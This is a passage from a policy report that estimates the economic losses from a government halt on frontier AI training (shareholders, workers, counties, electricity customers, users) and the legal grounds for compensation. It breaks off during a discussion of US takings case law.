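Companies outside AI lose $4.2 trillion in market value at first and recover almost all of it. The initial drop comes partly from panic and partly from margin calls, which force people who borrowed to buy shares to sell them. Later these companies benefit from lower interest rates, which McCluskey puts at 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $51 today at 7% and $35 at 11%. Across all sectors, shareholders recover $7.3 trillion of the immediate loss within a year, so a government that based compensation on the first day's prices would also pay for this temporary loss.

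The program's printed output also includes an "implied" loss of $839.5 trillion in the market value of the AI sector. This can't be right, since all the companies in the model are together worth $72 trillion. The figure is 7.5 times the present value of the lost revenue, $111.9 trillion. Investors often value a company at a multiple of one year's sales. The present value already includes the lost revenue for every year to 2040, so multiplying it counts the same years again.

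Only part of the lost revenue would have been profit. If that part were a fifth, the present value of the lost profits would be about $22 trillion, close to the $20 trillion estimate. But the 20% margin is a guess, and at 10% the loss would be about $11 trillion.

### The first trading day after the slowdown call

Markets had a chance to react to a milder version of this scenario on Monday, 14 September 2026. Amodei had published his call for a slowdown on the Saturday, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk had backed him. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a widely used index of chip stocks was down almost 6% that morning. Among the big chip buyers, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon did worst, falling 1.6%.

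Some chip stocks recovered a little before the close. AMD, down at least 5% in the morning, finished 4.4% lower. Nvidia fell 3.4%, losing $177 billion in market value (郑, 2026, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*). The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, fell 7.3%.

In *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, Choe (2026) reports that the S&P 500 slipped only 0.5% and that more of its companies rose than fell. Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe, software companies whose shares had fallen sharply earlier because investors feared AI competitors, each gained more than 5%. Gains like these are transfers, which a careful estimate has to set against the losses.

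The direction of the chip makers' shares agrees with McCluskey's model, but the hyperscalers' shares mostly went the other way.

### Why a buyer of chips might gain

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, companies such as Microsoft and Google could stop building data centers and rely on the ones they have. Revenue could keep rising while spending fell. Amazon did something similar with warehouses after the pandemic. Bank of America expects the five largest hyperscalers to invest about $795 billion this year and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to IT之家's *行业呼吁控制AI研发节奏* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story.

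When a company cancels an investment, its shareholders save the money it would have spent but lose the income the investment would have earned. Suppose a company cancels $90 billion of data centers (the figures are invented). If the data centers would have brought in income worth $75 billion today, shareholders gain $15 billion. If that income would have been worth $120 billion, they lose $30 billion.

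A company might knowingly make a poor investment because it fears that its rivals will take its customers if it doesn't. MacCarthy and Klaus compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A halt that bound every lab would let them stop together. 财联社's *“AI领头羊”放慢节奏影响几何？* (2026) reports that some investors in Asia also saw a benefit in slower development, since companies would have more time to earn money from what they had built.

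September's prices are decent evidence that hyperscalers could gain from a mild, coordinated slowdown, but little evidence of how a strict halt would affect them. Their shares rose on talk of a slowdown that would have left their customers in place. In McCluskey's scenario, AI revenue in the first year is 40% lower than it would have been, and cloud owners lose income as well as future growth.

The distinction matters for compensation because a hyperscaler could claim losses on its training chips even if the halt had raised the value of the company as a whole.

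### From one day's prices to the full loss

An event study uses the price change after a piece of news to estimate what the news is worth to investors. When the news only makes a halt more likely, the basic formula is

full loss = price change ÷ change in the probability of a halt.

A share's price is roughly the average of its value with a halt and without one, weighted by how likely investors think each is. If a halt would cut the share's value by 60%, then raising the probability of a halt by 10 percentage points lowers the price by about 6%. The formula reverses this calculation, dividing the fall in price by the rise in probability to estimate how much value a halt would remove.

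| Rise in the probability of a halt | Full loss implied by a 6% fall | Full loss implied by Nvidia's 3.4% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30% | 17% |
| 10 points | 60% | 34% |
| 5 points | 120% | 68% |

If the probability of a halt rose by only 5 percentage points, a 6% fall in share prices would imply that a halt would wipe out 120% of the shares' value. That is impossible, since a share can't be worth less than nothing, so either something besides the prospect of a halt contributed to the fall or investors overreacted. McCluskey's figure of a 56% loss for chip makers would fit a 6% fall if the probability had risen by about 11 points.

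Nobody knows how much the probability of a halt rose. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could in principle provide an estimate. McCluskey lists several about an AI pause, including one on whether an international pause on large training runs will be in effect on 1 January 2028. But few people trade in such markets, and the question has to match the halt the government is considering.

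An 11-point rise in the probability of a government-ordered halt seems too high. Amodei hadn't asked for one, and President Trump dismissed the need for new guardrails that same Monday. Luria doubted that even a voluntary slowdown was real, because no lab had announced a moratorium on training. Investors may have expected only that the labs would order fewer chips. In that case, dividing the fall by the probability of a halt doesn't estimate what shareholders would lose in a halt.

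Other news could have moved prices too:

- Brent crude oil came close to $110 a barrel and ended the day up 1%, at $105.68, after an attack put an important Saudi pipeline out of service.
- The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years.
- Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates that Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).
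- Altman had said that OpenAI would probably put off selling shares to the public until 2027. This gives another reason for the 10.7% fall in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI.

The ten-year yield finished that day at 4.98%, barely above Friday's 4.96%. Higher interest rates usually hurt shares in fast-growing companies most, because more of their profits lie far in the future, but it's hard to see how so small a rise could have sent chip makers down and software companies up. The gap between those two groups is better evidence of the slowdown call's effect than the fall in any one index. Still, chip stocks had been weak for months. US chip shares were already 14% below their June peak before the market opened, as 财联社 reported, and Nvidia had lost about 5% in the four trading days before Amodei's essay.

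An analyst can remove some of this noise by subtracting the change in a share's price that would normally accompany the market's movement that day. If chip stocks usually move twice as much as the market, a 0.5% market decline explains one percentage point of their 6% fall. The remaining five points are attributed to the news, although this correction subtracts too much if the news also pulled down the market.

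The formula also shows how much rumors of an order can distort the share price on the day before it. If investors already think a halt is 20% likely, the price will fall by only 80% of the full loss on the day of the order. A government that based compensation on the previous day's close would underpay people who had held the shares since before the rumors began, and the error would grow the longer it debated the halt in public.

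### The November fall and its disputed cause

The market fell much further after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress. The S&P 500 rose by 1.6% the day after the vote, but *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) describes how fear of limits on data centers drove down the shares of their suppliers. Vistra, which sells electricity, fell 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13%. Nvidia fell 3%, while some of the biggest technology companies rose.

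On Thursday the decline spread to the largest technology companies. Nvidia fell 9% and Broadcom 10%, and the S&P 500 closed down 4.4%, a loss of nearly $3 trillion. Stevenson (2026) notes in *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes* that the index was still only about 6% below its record, whereas it lost about 49% after the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

Trump blamed the voters, whereas MacCarthy and Klaus mainly blame overinvestment. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) reports that press coverage mentioned both explanations and did not establish that the election was the only cause.

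The order of events suggests that both fear of restrictions and doubts about AI's profitability contributed to the losses. Investors knew most of the election results by Wednesday morning. That day, suppliers' shares fell and some of their customers' shares rose, much as they had in September, which is what one would expect if investors feared restrictions on building. Thursday's broader fall fits doubts about profitability better, since it followed overnight selling in Asia and weaker earnings at some technology companies. But investors sometimes need more than a day to absorb news, so nobody can divide the $3 trillion between the two causes with much confidence.

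The $3 trillion loss would not measure the cost of a training halt, even if regulation had caused all of it. Local limits on new data centers would make existing ones scarcer and possibly more valuable, whereas a training halt would free up computing power and could make existing data centers less valuable.

### Who owns the shares

US households held about $51 trillion in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, according to Econbrowser's *What If?*, an analysis of Federal Reserve figures. In the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest tenth of households held close to nine-tenths of these assets in 2025, and the richest 1% held about half. The poorer half of households held about 1%.

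If household portfolios fell by McCluskey's 27.8%, households would lose about $14 trillion. The richest tenth would lose more than $12 trillion of that, and the poorer half only about $0.14 trillion. Paying shareholders in proportion to their losses would therefore send most of the money to wealthy people, which bears on whether to pay them at all.

Pension funds spread the losses more widely. A fund with half its money in shares would lose about 14% of its assets in the same fall. If the employer behind a traditional plan is a city or state, its taxpayers cover the shortfall. Members of such a plan may lose little as savers but still pay for part of the fall through their taxes.

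Foreigners have about $18 trillion of exposure to American shares, according to an Economist article in the Bunbury Herald. A 27.8% fall would cost them about $5 trillion. A US program that compensated every shareholder in full would send that sum abroad, and one that paid only Americans might provoke disputes with other governments.

Employees of frontier labs hold much less in total, but many have a large part of their wealth in one company. A halt could reduce the value of their shares just as their jobs became less secure. They also can't always sell in advance. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a public market, and newly listed companies commonly bar staff from selling for several months.

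Anthropic's new shareholders bought recently. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the first day's closing value of about $1.75 trillion, those shares were only about 5% of the company. Founders, employees and earlier investors owned the rest.

By 4 December the price was about 45% above the offer, or roughly $120, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If it then fell by McCluskey's 69%, to about $37, a buyer at the offer price would have lost $46 a share and a buyer on 4 December would have lost $83. The choice of reference price could therefore nearly double the claim. All these buyers bought after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, so the prices they paid presumably allowed for some risk of one.

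### How the losses would reach the wider economy

People spend less when their shares fall, even if they don't sell any. Economists call this the wealth effect. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, estimates it at 2 cents of spending for each dollar of share wealth, so a $10 trillion loss would reduce spending by $200 billion, or 0.65% of US output. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate of 2.7 cents. At those rates, the $14 trillion household loss would cut spending by roughly $280 billion to $380 billion, or about 0.8% to 1.1% of output.

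Shareholders' losses would also affect people who own no shares. The top 10% of earners accounted for half of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to Moody's research cited by Fortune (2025). A waiter with no savings can lose shifts when wealthy customers eat out less.

The second channel is investment. If companies stop building data centers, construction firms and equipment makers lose orders, but much of that loss would fall outside the United States. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) assumes that 75% of the extra data-center investment is spent on imports. Using a Federal Reserve model of the US economy, it estimates that the boom had raised output by only about 0.3% through investment, and by about 0.6% once the rise in share prices is included. If investment and share prices both went into reverse, growth would be about half a percentage point lower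 in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which would not be a recession.

The research firm Capital Economics also expects limited damage to the US economy. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimated that a retreat from AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). He expects Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, to suffer more. His colleague Stephen Brown lists falling share prices as a separate risk to consumer spending.

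Gita Gopinath, an economist and former senior official at the International Monetary Fund, gave a much darker estimate in October 2025. A crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could destroy more than $20 trillion of US household wealth and take up to two percentage points off growth, India Weekly reported. Investors elsewhere would lose another $15 trillion, according to The Indicator from Planet Money (2025), which also notes that high public debt would limit the US government's ability to soften the blow. (Her $20 trillion covers American households alone, while McCluskey's is the loss to all owners.)

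Much of the disagreement is about how far share prices would fall. If spending falls by 2.7 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, Gopinath's $20 trillion loss would reduce it by $540 billion, or about 1.6% of US output, which is most of the two points she estimates. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, Mitra and Rapach (2026) project declines in consumption that are large by historical standards if the S&P 500 falls by 25%, 35% or 50%. McCluskey's 27.8% is near the bottom of that range. Mitra and Rapach also find that spending responds more strongly to share wealth than it used to.

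None of these economists estimated the effect of a halt. Brown's reasoning depends on demand for AI services staying steady and builders finishing the projects they have started. Both are plausible under a short ban on training, so the mild estimates suit that case best. A strict international halt could stop construction abruptly and remove much of the expected growth in demand, so the damage might be closer to Gopinath's estimate.

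Compensating shareholders would be a very expensive way to prevent a recession. If they spent 2.7 cents of each dollar they received, the government would have to pay out $37 to support one dollar of spending. The same money would support far more spending if it went to people who had lost their jobs, because they would spend most of it.

### Counting each loss once

A company's shares are worth roughly the value of its future income minus its debts, and some of that income comes from its chips and buildings. Suppose the owner of the 100,000 chips in the earlier valuation example loses $1.9 billion of rent. If it can still repay its debts, the value of its shares should also fall by about $1.9 billion, which is the same loss measured a second way. If the government paid both the company for its chips and the shareholders for the fall in their shares, it would spend about $3.8 billion to cover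 a $1.9 billion loss.

The company's market value may well fall by more than the loss on its assets. If it falls by $5 billion, the loss on chips might account for $1.9 billion of that, and perhaps another $2 billion is profit that investors expected from data centers the company had not yet built. The remaining $1.1 billion might be panic that fades within months. An official who added the $1.9 billion chip claim to the $5 billion would count the chip loss twice.

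Adding up share losses across companies similarly counts some losses twice when one company owns part of another. Amazon and Alphabet both own stakes in Anthropic. If hyperscalers owned 30% of the labs in McCluskey's model, about $0.6 trillion of the labs' $2.1 trillion loss would also appear in the hyperscalers' share prices. Adding the losses of pension and mutual funds would repeat the losses on the shares they hold.

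Share prices are more useful as a check on claims for chips and buildings. If a company claims $10 billion for its assets but the combined value of its shares and bonds has fallen by only $4 billion, either investors had already expected some of the loss or the company has gained elsewhere from the halt. An auditor should find out which before the government pays.

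## Counting losses to workers, towns, electricity customers and users

Share prices don't reflect most of the losses a halt would cause for people who don't own shares or chips. An electrician may lose a project, a county may lose tax revenue from servers, and a household may have to help pay for a power line that nobody uses. People who would have used a better model would lose too. Estimates of these losses must come from job counts, budgets and contracts. Some people in every group would be better off.

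### Builders, technicians, chip staff and researchers

A halt would affect construction workers early, because owners can stop a half-built project within weeks. US construction firms employed about 8.3 million people in January, according to Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026), but official figures don't count data-center builders separately. Fortune (2026) reported that nonresidential specialty contractors, such as electrical and plumbing firms, had added 95,000 jobs since August 2024. That figure is only a rough guide to data-center employment, because it includes some people who build hospitals or factories and leaves out data-center builders who already had their jobs before then.

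CBS News cites a far larger number, 4.7 million temporary construction jobs, from the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed. That is more than half of the US construction workforce, so it can't be a count of people working at one time. A government should ask for payroll records before paying anyone based on such a projection.

Few of the jobs are permanent. A project with over 1,000 builders may need only about 100 permanent staff, according to Construction Owners' *AI data center boom raises job concerns*. Georgia's state auditors counted 28,350 data-center construction jobs in 2025 and 5,471 permanent ones, according to Classet's *How many jobs does a data center create*. The statewide ratio of construction jobs to permanent jobs is lower, presumably because the permanent total includes staff at older sites.

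Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* gives the most careful estimate of permanent jobs. It compares places where data centers opened with places where companies announced one and then cancelled it, which avoids crediting data centers with growth already under way. A typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs, and wages didn't change. The data stop in 2024, before most of the giant AI campuses opened, so the largest sites may support more jobs.

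Technicians in those permanent jobs would be fairly safe under a ban on training alone, because a data center that switches to inference still needs people to replace failed servers and maintain the cooling. They would lose their jobs if the order closed the data center, or if rents fell so far that the owner closed it.

Chip-industry staff would lose their jobs later, as orders ran out. *Chipping Away* (2023), by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics, puts US chip employment at about 345,000. Many of those workers make chips for cars, phones and other products, so only some of the jobs depend on AI. Much of the manufacturing workforce for AI chips is in Taiwan and South Korea, which would have their own claims to compensation.

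AI researchers would lose little under a limit on computing alone but a great deal under the MIRI agreement. If a halt brought down technology investment generally, the losses would spread well beyond the labs. Ramzanali recalls that Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs in the dot-com bust.

### From a lost job to a lifetime loss

Losing a steady job usually costs a worker far more than the pay missed while unemployed. People often restart at lower wages because they have lost their seniority and some of their skills were useful only to their old employer. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records to follow men who had worked for the same firm for at least three years before losing their jobs in a mass layoff. Over 20 years, discounted at 5% a year, their lost earnings averaged 1.4 years of previous pay if national unemployment was below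 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

Take a technician who earns $93,000, roughly the pay that Meta's permanent jobs in Louisiana must offer to qualify for a tax break, according to KPEL. The expected lifetime loss is

1.4 × $93,000 = about $130,000,

or about $260,000 if the layoff comes in a deep recession. If 100,000 such people lost their jobs, the total would be $13 billion to $26 billion, around a tenth of 1% of the $20 trillion that McCluskey expects shareholders to lose. Unemployment insurance would cover some of it, though in most states for no more than 26 weeks.

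These averages don't fit most construction workers, who expect to move on when a project ends. Suppose an electrician earns $2,000 a week on a data center with a year of work left. If she spends eight weeks looking for work and then takes a job at $1,700 a week for the other 44, the halt costs her about $29,000. After that year she would have been looking for a new project anyway.

Whether eight weeks is realistic depends on what else is being built. According to Fortune, 92% of construction firms that were hiring last year had trouble finding qualified workers, and data centers had drawn crews away from apartments, factories and health-care buildings. Those projects could employ many people after a halt, and customers waiting for those buildings would gain. But if falling share prices caused a recession, developers might cancel apartment projects as well.

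Compensation in proportion to lost earnings would heavily favor researchers. If 10,000 of them earned $1 million a year each (an invented figure) and lost 1.4 years of pay, the bill would be $14 billion, slightly more than the bill for the 100,000 technicians. The formula may not suit researchers, because it is based on ordinary employees and researchers might quickly find other jobs.

A halt would also let some people keep their jobs longer. Suppose a future model would have replaced an office worker earning $93,000, and the halt postpones that by five years. At a 5% discount rate, losing $130,000 five years later is equivalent to losing $102,000 today, so the delay is worth $28,000 to the worker. A million such workers would gain $28 billion, more than the 100,000 technicians would lose even in a recession. Some would retire first and avoid the loss altogether.

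That gain counts as a benefit to workers, but most of it is a transfer from their employers, who go on paying wages they would otherwise have saved. It is also hard to say who receives it. Companies can already replace some staff with existing models, so a halt protects only people whom it would take a better model to replace. Unlike the technician, who knows she has lost her job, an office worker may never find out that the halt saved his.

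### Loudoun County's dependence on new equipment

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. They will bring the county an expected $1.3 billion in tax revenue this year (Sowers, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, 2026), almost 40% of its total (Marketplace, *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end*, 2026). The county has spent the money on schools and roads and cut property taxes by about 30% over the past decade.

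Loudoun County's adopted budget for the fiscal year that began in July totals $5.4 billion, including $2.1 billion to operate the schools, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. The county taxes data-center equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, about five times the $0.805 rate on real estate.

The assessed value of data-center computers falls quickly. Under the 2026 schedule in DMA's *Virginia Loudoun County property tax updates*, the county taxes them on 60% of their original cost in the first year, then 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% and finally 5%. A $100 million batch of servers therefore brings in about $2.5 million in its first year and $0.2 million in its sixth. The county needs companies to keep buying servers to keep its revenue steady.

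Suppose they had spent the same amount every year and scrapped equipment after six years. The schedule then gives the fall in equipment tax after a halt:

| Tax year after the halt | Purchases fall by half | Purchases stop |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 36% |
| Second | 32% | 64% |
| Third | 41% | 82% |

If tax on equipment makes up $1 billion of the $1.3 billion, and tax on buildings and land makes up the rest, halving equipment purchases would cost Loudoun about $180 million in the first year and $410 million in the third. Stopping purchases entirely would cost about $820 million in the third year, or 15% of the current budget.

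If a strict halt made old chips more valuable, Loudoun wouldn't share in the gain, because its schedule values machines only by their age and original cost. A ban only on training might do the county little harm. Its data centers grew up around internet companies and fiber networks from the 1990s on, so much of their work is presumably ordinary cloud business that would continue.

The county has already had a smaller shortfall. One year it overestimated its revenue because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to power grid problems, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. Officials then proposed a reserve of more than $70 million, and the county has since created one. The proposed amount would cover less than half of the first-year loss if purchases halved.

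Data centers supply 69% of the growth in Loudoun County's tax revenue, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The overview also describes the county board as recognizing that the building boom will end, and Loudoun could not reasonably claim compensation for growth that was about to end anyway. The coalition, a civic group, wants the county to use the extra revenue to borrow less. A county that did so would need less help after a halt than one that had committed the money to salaries, but a compensation formula based only on lost revenue would treat both the same.

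Virginia's state budget could also lose revenue. A new state tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers should raise up to $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. This revenue would fall less than Loudoun's because the tax per kilowatt-hour is the same for a five-year-old chip as for a new one.

### Richland Parish's unfinished campus

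Meta is building Hyperion, a $50 billion data-center campus, in Richland Parish, a rural area in northeast Louisiana. Construction has already made the parish richer. The parish collected $38 million in sales tax in the first quarter of 2026, six times as much as a year earlier, according to Louisiana Radio Network's *Meta's $50 billion AI data center already driving economic growth* (2026). Wright (2026) reports in *Quiet Louisiana parish on edge over Meta's plans* that schools have used the money for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000.

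If construction stopped and sales tax returned to its earlier level, the parish would lose about $32 million a quarter, or $127 million a year. It would have lost most of that anyway when the builders finished. An official at the parish chamber of commerce told Moneywise that sales tax at that level "may be somewhat temporary." The halt would therefore cost the parish the extra sales tax from the remaining years of construction, plus any property tax from the finished campus. The damage to the schools would be limited because bonuses are easier to stop than permanent raises.

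The property tax would have been modest for a campus of that size. KPEL reports that for the second phase, Meta qualifies for a 60% reduction by 2032 if it creates 300 permanent jobs. Louisiana's governor has promised more than 1,000 permanent jobs and 7,500 construction jobs, so a claim for lost permanent jobs could be over three times as large if it used his figure instead of the one in the tax agreement.

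TechRadar's *Meta to receive over $3 billion in tax breaks* reports an estimate that the tax breaks are worth $3.3 billion, made when Meta expected the campus to cost $10 billion. If a halt leaves the campus unfinished, Louisiana loses what it spent to prepare for it, such as the cost of roads and public services, and the taxes Meta would have paid despite the tax breaks. The $3.3 billion isn't part of the loss, because Louisiana was never going to collect it.

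The state and the parish would have separate claims. State law grants the sales-tax exemption, while Meta and parish officials negotiated the property-tax reduction, according to WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026). Compensation for lost property tax would therefore need to go to the parish, which had counted on that revenue, rather than to the state.

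### People who would welcome the loss

More than 100 American communities have enacted moratoriums on data centers, according to Brookings. In Loudoun County, a retired teacher on a fixed income told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop data centers. If all of the county's roughly 145,000 households paid that much, the extra revenue would be about $220 million a year, enough to cover the first-year loss from halved purchases but not the second-year loss. Her view may not be typical, and other residents object to higher taxes.

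Air pollution gives some neighbors a stronger complaint than the view does. LeFlore describes a site in Memphis where xAI has run dozens of gas turbines since 2024, most of them without air-quality permits for about a year. The surrounding community is mostly Black and already had the most asthma-related emergency visits in Tennessee. A halt would help these residents only if the turbines ran less. The air would be no cleaner if xAI moved the chips from training to inference.

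House prices are one way to measure such harms. Brookings found that average prices rose by 2% to 5% in local labor markets that gained a large data center. Houses next to the site can still lose value, so this average is not a reason to dismiss the neighbors' complaints.

### Electricity customers

A regulated utility that builds a power line adds its cost to the rate base, the total investment on which the regulator lets it earn a return. Each year it may charge customers for

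operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × investment not yet recovered.

Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and substations for a new 200-megawatt data center, depreciates them over 40 years and earns an 8% return. Excluding operating costs, it charges $21 million in the first year, made up of $5 million in depreciation and $16 million in return. If the data center never opens, someone still has to cover that charge. The regulator can make the utility's shareholders absorb some of it, especially if the investment was imprudent. Otherwise, unless the utility finds another user for the equipment, its other customers pay, about $21 each in the first year if there are a million of them.

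Ohio has tried to move that risk back to the data centers. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, to create a special tariff, and PUCO (2025) gave protection of other customers from underused investments as a reason. The terms, as set out in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, apply to new data centers of 25 megawatts or more:

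- The contract lasts for a build-up period of up to four years plus another eight.
- The customer pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity in most cases, even if it suspends service.
- It must post collateral worth half of all its minimum payments, unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash.
- It can leave early only after the fifth year following the build-up, and must then pay 36 months of minimum charges.
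- If it cancels before the power is switched on, it repays the full cost of construction.

A 200-megawatt data center would pay for 170 megawatts however little it used. At a hypothetical charge of $10 per kilowatt a month, that comes to $20.4 million a year, almost exactly the cost of the line in the example. Over a 12-year contract, with lower minimums during the build-up, the customer would owe about $220 million and post about $110 million of collateral. The exit fee would be $61 million. Leaving at the earliest date would save nothing on minimum charges, because five years of charges plus a fee equal to three more years adds up to the eight years the customer had signed up for.

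This protects households well, but a long halt could expose gaps. After 12 years, $140 million of the $200 million line would still be unrecovered. If the customer went bankrupt early, the collateral would cover only half of what it owed. Data centers that already had service or a contract are also exempt for now. According to News From The States, AEP had signed agreements to connect 4,000 megawatts of data centers by 2030, as much as all of Central Ohio used at its peak in 2023.

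Under the tariff, a customer owes the minimum if it is "choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend or terminate service", so the owner of a data center closed by the government could argue that the minimum isn't owed because the closure wasn't a choice. A regulator could settle this now by stating in the tariff that a halt doesn't excuse payment. The owner would then bear the cost and might include it in a claim against the government.

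Other states are adopting similar rules. Virginia regulators approved an 85% minimum charge for transmission from January 2027 and a 14-year commitment for new large customers. Under the new split of transmission costs, a typical household's bill would rise by $0.94 a month instead of $2.90, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. But Utility Dive reports that households still share the cost of larger upgrades farther up the grid, which regulators haven't assigned directly to data centers.

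Congress has considered a weaker national measure. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make state regulators consider charging sites of 100 megawatts or more for all the infrastructure built to serve them, including any left stranded if they cancel. Saunders (2026) points out in *AIPolitics 29* that regulators would have to answer in writing but could reject the idea. The bill passed its House committee 52–0 and went to the floor in September.

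Power plants add to the risk for other customers where utilities own them, as in Louisiana. Meta's contract with the utility Entergy runs for 15 years, but a gas plant can operate for 30 or more. A growing region may need the plant anyway, in which case other customers lose little.

A halt could also lower electricity bills. On the PJM grid, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, the yearly cost of securing enough power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, and data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, according to Brookings. Their share is about $8 billion a year, or $125 per person, although businesses pay part of it. If a halt slowed the growth in demand, customers might save more from lower supply costs than they lost on unused power lines. The savings would be delayed because PJM sets these prices at auctions held in advance, and they would be very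 small if the same chips kept running for inference.

### Benefits that users would wait for

Users would lose the difference between what they could have done with better models and what they can do with the existing ones. For one person that might be a cheaper tax adviser, and for another a drug that researchers discover three years later. If a benefit worth V today arrives D years late, the cost of the delay is

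V × (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^D).

At a 5% discount rate, delaying a $100 billion benefit by three years costs about $14 billion. Treating the whole $100 billion as lost would overstate the cost sevenfold.

It is harder to identify which benefits a halt would delay. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, lists improvements that could continue without new frontier models. Developers could still fine-tune existing models (adjust them with a little extra training) and build better software around them, and companies could still reorganize their work. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of how much economic growth or capability would be lost.

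Some evidence suggests that these improvements are large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools or letting it try several answers. Most helped as much on the relevant tests as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped much more. Reorganizing work can take even longer. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) showed that factories needed roughly four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to change their layout.

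The loss is very sensitive to how much of the progress would continue. Suppose users now get $100 billion a year of value from AI beyond what they pay for it, and that without a halt this would grow by 40% a year. During a three-year halt, only the growth that comes from better use of existing models continues:

| Share of growth from better use | Yearly growth under the halt | Value lost over three years |
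|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 30% | $92 billion |
| Half | 20% | $174 billion |
| A quarter | 10% | $246 billion |

Nobody has measured that share well enough to choose a row. McCluskey's range for a similar assumption was about as wide. The table also leaves out any loss after the halt, while new models catch up, and any gain from cheaper access if labs move their research chips to serving customers.

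AI companies' revenue doesn't capture everything users would lose. Many people use AI for free, and those who pay often value it at more than the price. A student who would pay $50 a month for a $20 subscription gets $30 of value that doesn't appear in any company's accounts. The other $20 is already part of the lab's revenue, so adding the student's full $50 to the lab's lost revenue would count that $20 twice.

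Discounting is least convincing for medicine. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a three-year delay means 30,000 more deaths, and the patients who die in the meantime don't benefit when it arrives later. The delay might be shorter if a shortage of places in clinical trials were holding the drug back, since even a far better model couldn't quickly create more. There might be no delay if researchers could find the drug with a specialized biology model that the halt exempted.

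## What the law would oblige governments to pay

Most people who lost money in a halt would have no legal right to compensation. In the United States, claims would rest mainly on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". An electrician doesn't own her next job, and a county doesn't own next year's tax revenue, so neither could claim for those losses under the clause.

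Suppliers would be little more likely to win compensation. NL Industries had built a costly fleet to carry spent nuclear fuel to a new reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, and the fleet became useless when President Carter kept the plant from opening. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most money claims against the federal government, held that losing a customer is not a taking. The same rule would apply to a chip maker that lost its orders because of a halt.

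Chips, buildings and trade secrets are property, and a halt could affect them. A court would first ask whether the government took the property itself, then whether a rule destroyed all its value. If neither happened, the court would weigh the circumstances of the case.

### When the government takes the property itself

To keep the raisin market orderly, a federal program made growers hand over part of their crop for free in some years, including 47% in 2002–03 and 30% the year after. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and just over $200,000 for disobeying. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the family in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), ruling that the government must pay for personal property it takes, such as a car, just as it must for a house.

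The Court accepted that a limit on production might have cost the growers as much as the seizure did, and that the government might not have had to pay for it. Compensation depends on how the government acts as well as on how much the owner loses. If the government seized the 100,000 chips in the earlier valuation example, it would owe their market value, perhaps $4.9 billion. If it banned large training runs instead and the rent fell by a third for four years, the owner would lose $1.9 billion and might receive nothing.

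### When a rule destroys all the value

David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two lots near a South Carolina beach, where he planned to build houses. Two years later the state banned building there, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a rule leaving land with no economically beneficial use is a taking, however good its purpose, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. Justice Scalia gave the example of a nuclear plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault, which the state could order removed without compensating the owner.

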